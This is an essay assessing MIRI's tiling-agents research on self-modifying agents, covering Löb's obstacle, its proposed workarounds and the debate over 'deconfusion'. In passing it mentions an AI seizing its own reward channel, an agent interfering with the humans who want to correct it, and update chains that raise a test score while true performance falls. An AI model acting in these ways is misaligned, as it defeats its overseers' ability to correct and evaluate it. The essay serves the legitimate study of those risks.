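# Was formalizing self-reference in agents worth it? The tiling-agents record as a test of the deconfusion argument

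## What the tiling-agents research was

Tiling-agents research is the mathematical study of when a machine that can rewrite itself, or build a successor, will keep the properties its designers gave it. An "agent" is any system that picks actions to reach a goal. A property "tiles" if an agent that has it will build only successors, and make only changes to itself, that preserve it. The name comes from floor tiles, because the same pattern repeats from one version of the agent to the next. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, began the work in late 2012 with a few outside mathematicians and computer scientists.

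### Why a self-rewriting machine raises a question of trust

When programmers change ordinary software, they can check the new version themselves. A program that edits its own code can make changes without a programmer checking them. Suppose such a program has an instruction never to delete a user's files, and it drafts a faster version of itself. The faster version has to be checked to make sure it still obeys the instruction. After the first rewrite, the program doing the checking has itself been rewritten. Small risks add up quickly. If each rewrite has an independent 1 percent chance of losing the instruction, the chance that the instruction survives a hundred rewrites is about 37 percent.

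An agent can't check a more capable successor by predicting what it will do and judging the result. A chess player who could foresee every move of a stronger opponent would already play as well as that opponent. So the older version has to reason about how its successor chooses, without knowing what it will choose. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff made this a requirement on any solution in the founding paper on tiling, and named it the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

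"Trust" has a narrower sense in this literature than in ordinary speech. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Abram Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport say that one agent trusts another if it does not prefer to modify the other when given the opportunity. The definition is relative to a stated set of possible modifications. It also applies outside self-modification, such as when a human decides whether to leave an AI system as it is, or when an AI system could interfere with the humans who want to correct it.

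Modest self-modification is now routine. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) describes the common pattern, in which an AI agent proposes a change to itself, such as a code patch, a rewritten prompt or a newly trained copy of the model, and an automated gate accepts or rejects it. The gate may be a set of tests, an automated reviewer or a reward model, which is a second model that scores the first one's output. All of these test a limited sample of behaviour, but we care about what the updated agent will do in every situation it meets.

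Moser and colleagues prove that better engineering cannot fully close this gap. If the programs under review are unrestricted, no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. They prove this by constructing an update that is good if the gate rejects it and bad if the gate accepts it. Limiting how long each test runs and how many proposals the gate considers restores guarantees, but only about the score on those limited tests. They also construct a chain of updates in which that score rises at every step while true performance falls.

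### Why the first model was an agent that acts only on proofs

None of these pipelines existed in 2012, and MIRI's researchers started from the strictest check they could think of. Their model agent has a goal and a list of possible actions, and it takes an action only after finding a mathematical proof that the action is acceptable. If it finds no proof, it does nothing. One of the possible actions is building a successor that follows the same rule.

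This setting is attractive partly because it makes trust exact. If everything is deterministic and all the agents reason from the same assumptions, trusting one's descendants means proving that whatever they conclude will be true, as the LessWrong wiki entry *Tiling Agents* explains. The researchers also used logic because, as Demski (2024) recalls in *Seeking Collaborators*, it already had well-developed tools for letting a system describe itself, while probability theory had none.

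Nobody offered the rule as a design for a working machine. An agent that waited for a proof before crossing the road would never cross. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, later wrote in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that the point of solving such problems was never to learn directly how to build a safe AI system.

### Proof, soundness and self-reference

A formal system consists of a precise written language, a set of starting assumptions called axioms, and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms describe the whole numbers with addition and multiplication. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by one of the rules. A computer can check a proof line by line. When logicians write that a system "proves" a statement, they mean only that such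 a list exists with the statement as its last line.

A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. Consistency is a minimum requirement because, under the usual rules, a single contradiction lets one derive every statement in the language, including "this action is acceptable" for any action. A system is sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is stronger than consistency, because a consistent system can still prove false statements about numbers, just as a witness can tell a false story without contradicting himself. An agent that acts on proofs needs soundness, since consistency alone doesn't rule out a proof that an unsafe action is safe.

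Formal systems can also express statements about their own proofs. Kurt Gödel showed how in 1931. One assigns a number to every symbol, and from these a number to every statement and every proof. The claim that a statement has a proof then becomes a claim that a number with certain arithmetical properties exists, and arithmetic can express that. Logicians write □φ for "the system proves φ". With this notation a system can state its own soundness one sentence at a time:

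$$\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$$

In other words, if the system proves φ, then φ is true. Every sentence of this form is true for a sound system, but the system cannot prove them all. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if a consistent formal system as strong as basic arithmetic proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true", then it already proves φ.

An accountant who may sign only what her own ledgers justify would face an everyday version of the problem. Under Löb's theorem, she can sign the statement "If my ledgers show that the firm made a profit, then it made a profit" only when the ledgers already show the profit, even though it seems like something any honest accountant could sign. She cannot give this guarantee for any figure she has not yet worked out, however accurate her ledgers are.

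Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. When φ is the statement 0 = 1, which arithmetic refutes, □φ → φ is equivalent to "there is no proof of 0 = 1", meaning that the system is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves this also proves 0 = 1, so a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, presents Löb's theorem as a strengthening of the self-reference behind Gödel's result.

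The model agent knows that its successor will act only on proofs. To approve the successor, it must infer "this action is acceptable" from "the successor has proved this action acceptable", even for actions it has not examined itself. By Löb's theorem, it cannot make this inference in general if both use the same formal system. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. In the simplest version of the model, an agent built to be as careful as possible cannot approve an exact copy of itself. The obstacle still appears in current writing on self-improving systems. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) lists it as a barrier to fully certifying a successor, and the design in that paper provides only approximate trust over a limited horizon.

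### MIRI and the people who took part

Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, and it took its present name in early 2013. MIRI (2024) gives its mission as addressing the most serious hazards of smarter-than-human AI. By its own account, MIRI spent the years from about 2006 to 2012 mainly building communities around these concerns, made agent foundations research a main focus in 2013, and gave priority to a more engineering-heavy programme from 2017 to 2020.

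Agent foundations research seeks mathematical descriptions of reasoning, decision and agency. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the institute's 2014 research agenda, groups its main problems under the heading "highly reliable agent designs". Tiling belongs to the part of the agenda on Vingean reflection, which concerns reasoning about agents more capable than oneself. The neighbouring parts cover how an agent can model a world that contains it, decision theory, and logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements that logic already settles but the reasoner has not had time to work out.

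People from outside MIRI took part in the research from the start. Of the four people at the first workshop, only Yudkowsky worked for MIRI. Paul Christiano was at the University of California, Berkeley, and Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász were at Google. Benya Fallenstein, then at the University of Vienna, joined for the second workshop and later became a MIRI researcher. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists the November 2016 meeting as the ninth in the series on "logic, probability, and reflection". The mathematicians John Baez and Will Sawin attended the sixth, in December 2013, as did Soares, who was still working at Google. Scott Garrabrant, Jessica Taylor and Demski became regular participants.

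### An outline of events

- November 2012: at the first workshop, the four participants showed that a careful way of assigning probabilities to statements avoids many classical paradoxes of self-reference, and MIRI (2013) suggested that a similar approach might work around Löb's theorem.
- April 2013: a three-week second workshop brought in eight more people, who worked on the Löbian obstacle and on programs that cooperate after reading each other's code.
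- October 2013: Yudkowsky and Herreshoff issued their draft paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, after circulating an early version in June.
- December 2014: MIRI published its research agenda, and the accompanying post, *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), listed six supporting papers, one of them on reliable reasoning for self-improving agents.
- September 2016: Garrabrant and several colleagues released logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, some weeks after MIRI, in *New paper* (2016), had promised "a major breakthrough in logical uncertainty".
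- November 2018: Soares published the post that made "deconfusion", roughly the removal of muddle from a subject, the institute's stated reason for doing work of this kind.
- January 2024: MIRI announced a change of strategy, and its *April 2024 Newsletter* named public communication and policy as the new top priority.
- June 2024: the agent foundations team, Garrabrant included, left to continue as independent researchers, a separation that MIRI (2024) put down to its leaders' growing pessimism about getting significant results in time.
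- March 2025: Demski, Hsia and Rapoport completed *Understanding Trust*, which sketches tiling results for agents that weigh probabilities instead of searching for proofs.
- May 2025: James Payor posted *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), on how a program that accepts provably safe successors might regain trust in itself.
- January 2026: Demski (2026), in *Understanding Trust Project Update*, reported a second paper, continuing weekly meetings and funding through the end of the year.

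The continuing effort is very small. In late 2024, Demski knew of no other past tiling researcher who was still working on it, and the 2025 project began with four people whom Demski was mentoring part-time. Demski also takes on trainees through MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. According to MATS's page on *Abram Demski*, the research question there is when a logical inductor representing human science should trust another representing the progress of AI.

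### The question under judgement

Fourteen years after the first workshop, nobody, including the researchers, has pointed to a deployed AI system that uses any of this research. The automated gates that Moser and colleagues describe rely on tests and scores, with no proof that a successor is safe. Soares guessed in 2018 that most people outside MIRI would regard its research as only of academic interest. Demski and colleagues wrote in 2025 that tiling theorems have "a long way to go" before they can give significant practical advice.

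Defenders of the tiling-agents research reply that its value lies in clearer thinking about self-trust, the researchers it trained, and later results such as logical induction, rather than in practical use. These are claims about what happened between 2012 and 2026, so the record can provide evidence for or against them. A benefit counts for little if it would have arrived at about the same time without the research. Since the research's value cannot come from the machines it was meant to make safe, the question is whether any other benefits made it worth doing.

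## What the deconfusion argument claims and how it could be tested

The word "deconfusion" comes from a November 2018 post by Nate Soares and other MIRI staff. To deconfuse a topic is, roughly, to make it possible to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". This definition doesn't require the work to produce a usable method. Soares quotes Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, as saying that without the idea of deconfusion, MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane".

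### The steps of the argument

The argument starts from Soares's suspicion that AI safety concepts such as "optimization" and "aiming" an AI at a task are less precise than a very powerful system would require. Part of his evidence is that he would have to be careful not to talk nonsense if someone pressed him to define either word.

Soares also gives the example of the chess program Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo, which would not take over the world even with implausible amounts of computing power, because they reason only about a board. Some dangers seem to arise only when a system reasons about the real world. A hunter-gatherer who thinks that spirits fill the forest is badly mistaken, but is still reasoning about the real world in a way that a chess program is not. Soares could not say what makes the difference, and he concluded that nobody could yet state the alignment problem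 precisely.

The next step in the argument is that powerful AI can arrive without clear concepts. Evolution produced human brains by selection, without any theory, and those brains pursue things like ice cream that merely correlated with leaving descendants. Engineers who train and select AI systems might get the same kind of result. If so, ordinary progress in the field won't clear up the confusion in time.

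The case for MIRI's research adds two claims to this worry. The first is that people can attack confusion directly, and that small groups often do it best. The second is that once someone understands a problem clearly, others can easily learn from them. Soares writes that in 1998 even serious thinkers said things like "we could just unplug it" about a dangerous AI, but that twenty years later a 14-year-old could skip that stage by reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

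The record since 2012 bears mainly on these last two steps. It can show whether working directly on one confusion, about self-trust, produced clarity and whether that clarity carried over to other work, but it can't settle whether safe AI needs such clarity.

### What the historical precedents support

Soares supports this argument with historical examples. The best mathematicians of 1700 could not coherently explain why eight plus infinity is still infinity. After Georg Cantor and others worked out an explanation, an undergraduate could learn it without being as clever as Cantor. Michael Faraday recorded his electromagnetic discoveries in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams, and James Clerk Maxwell turned them into a few equations. Archimedes solved what we now call calculus problems nearly two thousand years before anyone could teach calculus as a method. A footnote adds other cases,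 including Augustin-Louis Cauchy's overhaul of analysis and the slow acceptance of complex numbers.

These cases show that deconfusion happens and that it spreads. They are much weaker evidence about the odds of any particular attempt, because Soares chose them knowing how they ended. Estimating those odds requires counting the failures too. In 1867 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms were knotted vortices in the ether, which led his friend Peter Guthrie Tait to begin cataloguing knots. Physicists dropped the vortex atom, but mathematicians kept studying knots, and knot theory is now a respectable field. The work was a success for topology but failed to explain atoms. Soares gives no count of such programmes, so his precedents don't yield a success rate.

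The historical analogies also fit loosely. Faraday could experiment with magnets and coils, and Maxwell's equations had to agree with the results. The tiling researchers had no self-rewriting agent to observe, so they could check their formalisms only against proofs and intuitions. Calculus is partly a counterexample, since people used it with great success for more than a century before Cauchy made its foundations rigorous. Soares also wants the understanding to come before dangerous AI does, a deadline Cantor did not face.

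MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013) opens with a closer precedent, causal inference. Philosophers argued for centuries about how anyone could learn what causes what. Some thought it impossible, while others kept clarifying ideas such as "counterfactual" and "correlation". The work began in philosophical confusion, as the work on self-trust did. But the same post warns that people are much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics without leaving something out than at turning mathematics into engineering. *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* (2021) describes how a researcher can come to prefer an inaccurate formalization to the informal idea, and then forget the idea. An agent that acts only on proofs is an obvious candidate for such a formalization, because it leaves out the uncertain reasoning by which people manage to trust themselves.

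### Whether the defence came after the fact

The deconfusion argument is older than the word, which dates from 2018, six years into a programme with no practical use to show. Yudkowsky had already made the argument in June 2013, when he announced the draft tiling paper in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, so it is unlikely to be an excuse devised later for the lack of results. He wrote that the paper's content was very far from how a realistic AI would work, but defended it with an analogy to chess. Knowing how to play perfect chess with infinite computing power is a long way from being able to build Deep Blue, but someone who can't describe even the infinite player is confused about chess and has no hope of building a finite one. Yudkowsky thought the paper's toy problems might stand in the same relation to a real self-modifying AI, though he admitted he couldn't be certain.

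In the comments he said the effort would be fully worthwhile if a reader came up with five key properties that the tiling architecture lacked, and that he wasn't saying this to cover himself in case of disappointment. His example was AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. The definition had made it possible to state formally what was wrong with such an agent, for example that it might seize control of its own reward channel.

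Besides the case for clarity, the 2013 announcement included a practical suggestion that something like proof might suit certain self-modifications at some stage of development, since a proof from true axioms, unlike a statistical test, adds no new risk at each rewrite. Three years later MIRI had largely given up this hope. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) agreed with a reviewer that people probably won't be able to prove strong claims about the AI systems they build.

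Those comments, written for a grant-making organisation that was deciding whether to fund MIRI, include an email that Yudkowsky sent before the outside reviews began. He describes progress in AI safety as a series of stages. People first joke that holding an AI's off switch might be dangerous. Then somebody sees in the joke the open problem of designing an AI that is indifferent to whether anyone presses the switch. A solution for an idealized machine comes later, and one that works with real machine learning much later. Stuart Armstrong's first proposal for this problem failed completely, but Yudkowsky still counts it as a lot of progress because a student who knows it won't repeat the mistake. He says most of the benefit comes from posing problems "crisply enough so that people can see they are open". He expected the complicated parts of any solution to be useless for real AIs.

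Yudkowsky stated this defence before the work was judged, and before Soares named it "deconfusion" in 2018. Soares also made a much larger claim about the stakes. He conceded that readers had to judge the supposed clarity mostly by abstract argument, with only weak support from concrete demonstrations.

Yudkowsky set his condition early, in 2013, but it was very easy to meet. It counted the programme as a success if somebody could list its shortcomings. By his own account, the paper already explained that its approach did not carry over to agents that weigh probabilities, and that it had no good treatment of agents with limited computing power. Soares proposed a harder test in 2016, when he hoped that a track record of "actually solving (or failing to solve) these problems" would eventually permit an objective judgement.

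### Four arguments that are easy to run together

People at MIRI did not all have the same reasons for the work. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, one MIRI participant says they had somewhat different reasons from Yudkowsky for turning to technical research at the start of 2013. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) separates four arguments that both defenders and critics in the wider debate had conflated.

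*Incidental utility* is the claim that agent foundations research produces some value for AI safety. For example, Wei Dai has argued that decision theory helps people understand AI failures caused by flawed decision procedures. He did not compare this benefit with what other research might offer.

*Deconfusion*, as Rice and Manheim define it, is the far more ambitious claim that becoming less confused about agency will help people align AI systems, and that they have no hope of doing so otherwise. It doesn't require a finished theory, because being much less confused might be enough.

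*Precise specification* and *prediction* are stricter versions of deconfusion, and both require an exact theory. Write P(x) for "we can understand and predict how system x will act, in a satisfying way". Precise specification needs a theory that makes P(x) true of at least one advanced AI, which engineers could then build from the ground up. Prediction needs a theory that makes P(x) true of every AI, including the opaque products of machine learning:

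$$\exists x\, P(x) \qquad \text{versus} \qquad \forall x\, P(x)$$

Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who argued for prediction, although some critics seemed to attack MIRI as if its researchers did. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth does argue for it.

Incidental utility is by far the easiest of the four to defend, since almost any competent research on reasoning will teach somebody something, but for the same reason it can't be used to choose what to work on. A commenter on the 2013 announcement raised this problem, asking why a self-improving AI should be modeled as a theorem prover rather than as the Chinese economy, which also improves itself, or a chess program that tunes its own weights. If there were ten billion equally plausible models, work on one of them would almost certainly be work on the wrong one. The commenter thought that spreading good reasoning and building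 up people who care about global welfare were better bets. Yudkowsky replied that a formal result about an economy building another economy would interest him too, and that research on a hard question has to start somewhere. That is a fair defence of doing the research at all, but it doesn't show that the research is better than the commenter's alternatives.

If the benefits that defenders now cite are real, they would show that the research was incidentally useful. To support Soares's argument, they would also have to include clarity that safe AI needs and that other research would not supply. Even the weaker claim could be false. Dai gave up decision theory partly out of concern that it could speed up AI capabilities, which would make the research's value negative.

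### Objections from Ngo and Shah

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objects that research on the safety of machine learning, like agent foundations, reduces confusion about minds and agency, and that cognitive psychology might too. In the comments on *Plausible cases for HRAD work* (riceissa, 2020), the forum post that Rice and Manheim later expanded, Ngo says he is very excited about conceptual work in general but doubts that precise technical research is the way to do it. He would draw more on cognitive science and less on mathematics and logic.

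One reply is that these problems were neglected. In 2016, Soares agreed that more conventional machine-learning research was a good place to focus effort, but argued that the existing community was well placed to do it, so MIRI could add more by taking questions that others were unlikely to prioritize. This reasonably explains why a small group might pick the strange problems, but it doesn't show that those problems matter more.

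Ngo's objection also raises the question of what deconfusion excludes. *Looking Deeper at Deconfusion* (adamShimi, 2021) argues that deconfusion belongs in applied work as much as in pure theory, and that it is always done with some application in mind, even if that is only curiosity. When Steven Byrnes asked whether any good alignment research falls outside the term, adamShimi listed proposed solutions such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and most interpretability work once the researchers know what they are looking for. So the term excludes some alignment research, but it doesn't separate MIRI's research from everyone else's.

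Rohin Shah objects to the number of steps between the theory and its use. As he understands the plan, a theory of rationality changes how people do machine learning, and that in turn makes an advanced AI safe. Each step is an inference, and small errors compound from one to the next. People can build many layers on a precise theory. A programmer who writes *x + y* never has to think about the circuits underneath, which is why a search engine can be built on logic gates. A less precise theory supports about one step. Knowing that bacteria evolve, a doctor can infer that overusing antibiotics will make the drugs less effective, but it would be hard to build anything several layers above that. Shah expects theories of rationality to remain imprecise.

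Demski replied in 2020 that high confidence doesn't require exact prediction. Security engineers argue from a few assumptions, each very likely, without an exact model of the attacker. Shah answered that the assumptions would have to be about the system someone actually builds, where a loose theory helps least. Another participant pointed out that computers keep working when some transistors fail, because their designers allow for some failure. Shah would be surprised if theories of rationality came with error bounds tight enough to support that kind of design.

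Shah accepts some deconfusion work. He thinks it is important to clear up the idea that we could just unplug a dangerous AI, and that work is only one step away from the systems people build. He objects that agent foundations research is further away. His objection seems right about building an agent from a theory, but a warning needs fewer steps than a design. For example, a warning not to count on a system to certify its own reasoning might follow fairly directly from Löb's theorem, if real systems resemble the model closely enough.

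### Five tests and what would fail them

Clarity is hard to measure. Soares notes that a clarified idea usually sounds obvious once stated, which makes the progress hard to see in hindsight. Researchers' own sense of clarity is also unreliable because, as adamShimi observes, people rarely notice that they are confused. Some things in the record can still be checked, and five questions about it seem worth asking.

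One test is whether people can now state something they could not state before. Soares's own example is logical induction. He says that a few years before 2018, nobody could write down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, and logical induction then provided one. The equivalent for tiling would be a definition, an impossibility result or an open problem about self-trust. It would count against the argument if logicians could already have stated the same thing in 1955, or if the statement applied only to agents that act on proofs, which nobody expects to build. Continued confusion would also count against it, and the symptoms adamShimi lists include using one word in shifting senses and disagreeing without ever finding the point at issue.

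If clarity passes easily from person to person, people with no tie to MIRI should eventually use the work. Soares said in 2018 that machine-learning researchers weren't using logical induction and weren't supposed to be, so a few years without outside use prove little. In the same post he announced that MIRI would keep most new results private, which makes the evidence after that date harder to interpret. But the main tiling paper has been public since 2013, and thirteen years is long enough to check for outside use. The argument would be weaker if nearly all the use came from MIRI's own circle, or if outsiders cited the work only in passing and their conclusions would stand without it.

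*Did later results depend on it?* The later work should take over a definition, a technique or at least a question from the tiling work. Coming later or sharing authors isn't enough. For example, Demski and colleagues work on agents that maximize expected utility, a case the 2013 paper left open, so the question clearly carried over. The argument would lose support if a later paper had reached its result from a different starting point, or if its derivation didn't need the tiling work.

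One test is whether the research changed a decision, for example by leading somebody to drop a design, fund a project or leave an AI system unmodified. Soares accepts a version of this test, since he writes that MIRI's findings must in the long run affect how humanity builds AI systems. If nobody can name a choice that came out differently, the chain Shah worries about has not yet affected practice. Testimony is weak evidence of such a change, because people often cite a theory to support something they had already decided to do.

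*Would it have happened anyway?* This question applies to every benefit that passes one of the other tests. The counterfactual value of research is the difference it makes:

$$\text{counterfactual value} = V(\text{world with the research}) - V(\text{world without it})$$

If a result is worth *b* a year and someone else would have found it *t* years later, the research added about *b* × *t* in value, not the result's entire value. A researcher who would otherwise have joined another AI safety group adds only the difference in value between the two careers. The research's net value also depends on what its staff and donors would have done instead, so it can be negative even if every theorem is correct.

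Nobody can observe that other world, but there is indirect evidence about it. If an independent group reached the same idea within a year or two, or an older literature already contained most of it, the counterfactual value is small. If a problem stood open for decades while nobody worked on it, that suggests the value is large. In 2016, Soares described MIRI's best results as "low-hanging fruit on strange branches" and said that such problems often fit awkwardly into academia. If he is right, other people would probably not have found those results soon. But when no established field wants to work on a problem, few outsiders will use the results, so evidence of high counterfactual value may come with evidence of little use.

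## The theorems: what became clearer about self-trust

The mathematics is mainly relevant to the first test, whether people can now state something about self-trust that they could not state before. Löb's theorem dates from 1955, so the tiling researchers get credit only for what they added to it. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed exactly where a careful agent's reasoning about its successor fails.

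### How the obstacle arises

Let T be the formal system in which a parent agent looks for proofs, and let G be the statement that the agent's goal is achieved. The parent takes an action *a* only after finding a proof in T that *a* leads to G:

$$\text{parent does } a \;\Rightarrow\; T \vdash (a \rightarrow G)$$

The symbol ⊢ means "proves". In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's example, the goal is for the numbers in two registers, which are slots in a computer's memory, to sum to 8 and multiply to 12. Suppose the parent considers building a successor that follows the same rule, with the same T, to fill in the registers.

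The parent can read the successor's code and prove that the successor writes a pair of numbers only after finding a proof that the pair works. For any action *b*:

$$T \vdash (\text{successor does } b \;\rightarrow\; \Box(b \rightarrow G))$$

That much is ordinary program checking. But the parent's own rule demands a proof that building the successor leads to G. It has to show that the successor's action will achieve the goal, and so far it has shown only that a proof of this will exist. It needs one more step:

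$$\Box(b \rightarrow G) \;\rightarrow\; (b \rightarrow G)$$

The statement "if T proves *b* → G, then *b* → G" asserts the soundness of T for a single sentence. By Löb's theorem, T proves this statement only if T already proves *b* → G. The parent needs the statement for every action *b* the successor might take, including actions that would fail to achieve G.

The pair 3 and 5 sums to 8 but multiplies to 15, and T can prove that it fails. The missing step for this pair is therefore "T does not prove a falsehood". That amounts to T's own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem prevents T from proving. So the parent can't rule out that its successor will write 3 and 5 because of a bogus proof, even though the parent relies on T for all its own actions.

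With numbers this small, the parent could solve the equations, get 2 and 6, and confirm that the successor will write them. But this works only if the parent can do all of the successor's thinking in advance, and the Vingean principle rules out relying on that.

In the register example, the parent gets stuck because it cannot infer that a statement is true from the fact that a proof of it exists. This obstacle is easy to confuse with undecidability, the fact that no program can determine how every other program will behave. But the successor's code is short, the parent understands all of it, and the successor is in fact safe.

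### What each workaround costs

The simplest way out is to give the parent a stronger system than its successor. PA+1 is Peano arithmetic (PA) with added axioms stating that whatever PA proves is true, PA+2 adds the same kind of axioms about PA+1, and so on. An agent using PA+3 can approve a successor that uses PA+2, which can approve one that uses PA+1, which can approve one that uses plain PA. The agent using plain PA can't approve any successor. So an agent that starts at PA+3 has at most three generations of successors, and each generation can vouch for less than the one before. Starting at PA+1,000,000 allows more generations, but still a finite number. Alan Turing had studied sequences of systems of this general kind in 1939, and Solomon Feferman in 1962, but using them to describe a line of machines was new.

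An infinite sequence of systems T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on lets agents keep approving successors without end. Each Tₙ has the axiom that Tₙ₊₁ is sound, provided that none of the first *n* proofs in standard set theory ends in a contradiction. An agent using T₀ can check this condition and approve a successor using T₁, which can do the same for T₂. But every system in the sequence also proves that standard set theory is inconsistent, because otherwise the systems could jointly prove their own consistency. Almost no mathematician believes that set theory is inconsistent, so the agents' trust in their successors would rest on systems that prove something very probably false.

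Fallenstein's method, parametric polymorphism, lets parent and successor use the same system. It adds a symbol κ that stands for some unspecified whole number. The system may then trust its own proofs, but at a discount of one:

$$\kappa > 0 \;\rightarrow\; \big(\Box\,\varphi(\kappa) \rightarrow \varphi(\kappa - 1)\big)$$

When κ is 0, the axiom is vacuously true. If every theorem of the system is true with κ equal to *n*, the axiom is true with κ equal to *n* + 1. By induction, the system is sound for every value of κ. Löb's theorem is not an obstacle, because the conclusion is weaker than the statement proved.

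Suppose the goal is "no accident in the next κ steps". The successor will act only on a proof that its action avoids accidents for κ steps. The parent trusts that proof for only κ − 1 steps, but it has checked the present step itself, which brings the total back to κ. It can therefore approve an exact copy of itself, and the copy can do the same. Because κ could be any number, someone outside the system can conclude that no accident ever happens, but the agent cannot prove this. Its goal must also be divisible into steps like this, and whenever it learns that its own system has proved something about κ, it may believe only the version with κ − 1 in place of κ. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff said that such technical methods only partly address the underlying puzzle.

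Later papers describe settings in which versions of these agents work. Fallenstein and Soares had shown that certain proof-based agents can approve similar successors wherever they can prove some convenient properties of the environment. MIRI's *New report* (2014) describes how Soares applied this result to causal graphs (diagrams of what affects what) by showing that graphs with a particular structure have such properties. The agent there is a "meliorizer", roughly one that departs from a default plan only when it has a proof that the change is an improvement.

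Benya Fallenstein and the computer scientist Ramana Kumar went furthest towards working software. In *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), they used HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic, a richer language than arithmetic. They built a model of the logic inside the logic itself and ensured that statements mean the same thing inside the model as outside. HOL4 could then infer "φ" from "φ is provable", but only by assuming a large cardinal, an infinite set so big that the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove it exists. This assumption serves the same purpose as the step from PA to PA+1. With an infinite hierarchy of such cardinals, they could also support "model polymorphism", a counterpart of the κ method for this logic.

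They had in mind a two-part machine in which an untrusted component suggests replacement programs and a small verifier accepts one only with a proof that it is safe. They supplied only proof tools for the verifier, and did not build the component that suggests programs or address an uncertain world. Still, a proof checker accepted their construction, which is a stricter standard than most of the tiling literature meets, so the construction probably contains no hidden gap.

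*Working through a small tiling result* (2025) uses a simpler trick. A program must always accept chocolate and may accept only "good" successors, where a good program accepts chocolate and accepts only good successors. If the program accepts a successor whenever it can prove the successor good, it cannot prove itself good, for the same reason that the parent cannot rule out 3 and 5. Payor changes the definition so that a program is good if it accepts chocolate and every successor it accepts is *provably* good. To approve itself, the program then has to show only that provably good successors are provably good, which is trivial.

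Payor calls the result brittle and says somebody suggested the idea about 13 years earlier. The program still rejects a successor that treats a proof that a proof of goodness exists as sufficient. Whoever runs the program must still trust its proof system to conclude that every descendant will take the chocolate. Under the changed definition, that trust is required of the person instead of the program, which may be how it should be. Payor is unsure whether this approach captures the true spirit of tiling or is just a hack.

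*A cheating approach to the tiling agents problem* raises the same doubt about the formal problem itself. In its toy version of the problem, an agent answers a hard mathematical question and designs a successor, which answers a harder question and designs its own successor, for a fixed number of rounds. The post's solution arguably satisfies every stated requirement, but "only by cheating in a new and unusual way". If a cheat can satisfy the requirements, they don't yet describe what the researchers want.

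### Whether the obstacle matters outside logic

The most common objection is that real reasoners never face the obstacle. People plan around their own future behaviour without proving that their reasoning is sound. They rely on experience and accept some risk of error, and a capable AI system could do the same.

Stuart Armstrong gave this objection a mathematical form in April 2013, when he observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Löb's argument chains together several inferences that each preserve certainty, but in probabilistic reasoning, confidence can fall at every step. An agent that is 90 percent sure of A, and 90 percent sure that A implies B, may be only 80 percent sure of B. Armstrong's observation removed one barrier to proving that some probabilistic agent trusts its successors, but as Demski and colleagues point out, he did not give such a proof.

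Paul Christiano, who had attended the first workshop, questioned the priority of this work in *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an essay on the website Arbital. Christiano accepts that an agent cannot formally believe that everything it believes is true, and that this raises open questions about logical uncertainty. But he thinks a reasoner of roughly human ability would handle self-modification correctly, as one more decision under such uncertainty. Researchers would then probably solve the problem while building such a reasoner, or could leave it for the reasoner to solve. A respondent quoted in a 2016 Open Philanthropy supplement agreed with Christiano but said there was room for legitimate disagreement.

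When other people dismissed the problem in 2013, Christiano replied that no known formal framework captured reasoning of the form "my decisions are good because my beliefs match reality". People evidently reason in some such way, so there was something left to understand. This argument defends the problem as philosophy, and it is compatible with thinking that safety researchers should work on something else.

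The most detailed exchange was about program verification. A graduate student with experience in that field argued that the agent can choose a successor that is easy to reason about. It could sort the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups, work out which groups can lead to which, and check the successor against that simplified model. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, and engineers have verified fairly complex systems with similar methods.

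Another participant imagined a robot arm that bakes cakes in a box containing a red button that kills a puppy. A safety module vetoes any action that might press the button. The participant asked why the module should have any trouble if the robot proposes to replace one sorting routine in its code with a faster one, since the module can check that the two routines give the same output.

Fallenstein, who was then modelling human and animal behaviour at Bristol University (MIRI, *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, 2013), replied that these methods depend on examining the particular program. That works for a sorting routine. But if an AI system builds a successor, which builds another, and so on, the millionth will rest on design principles that neither the first system nor its programmers could follow. Anyone who wants to approve the first system has to argue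 in general terms that each system builds only safe successors because its predecessor made sure of it. The first system must be able to argue the same way, and this general argument runs into Löb's theorem.

Earlier in the exchange, Fallenstein had asked how the critic would fare as a brain emulation (a detailed software copy of a human brain) trying to improve itself through billions of small changes. Fallenstein worried that ordinary careful reasoning would either let a fatal error through or approve too few changes. A 99 percent chance of surviving a billion independent changes requires a failure rate of about one in a hundred billion per change. Fallenstein knew of no way to reach that level except formal proof.

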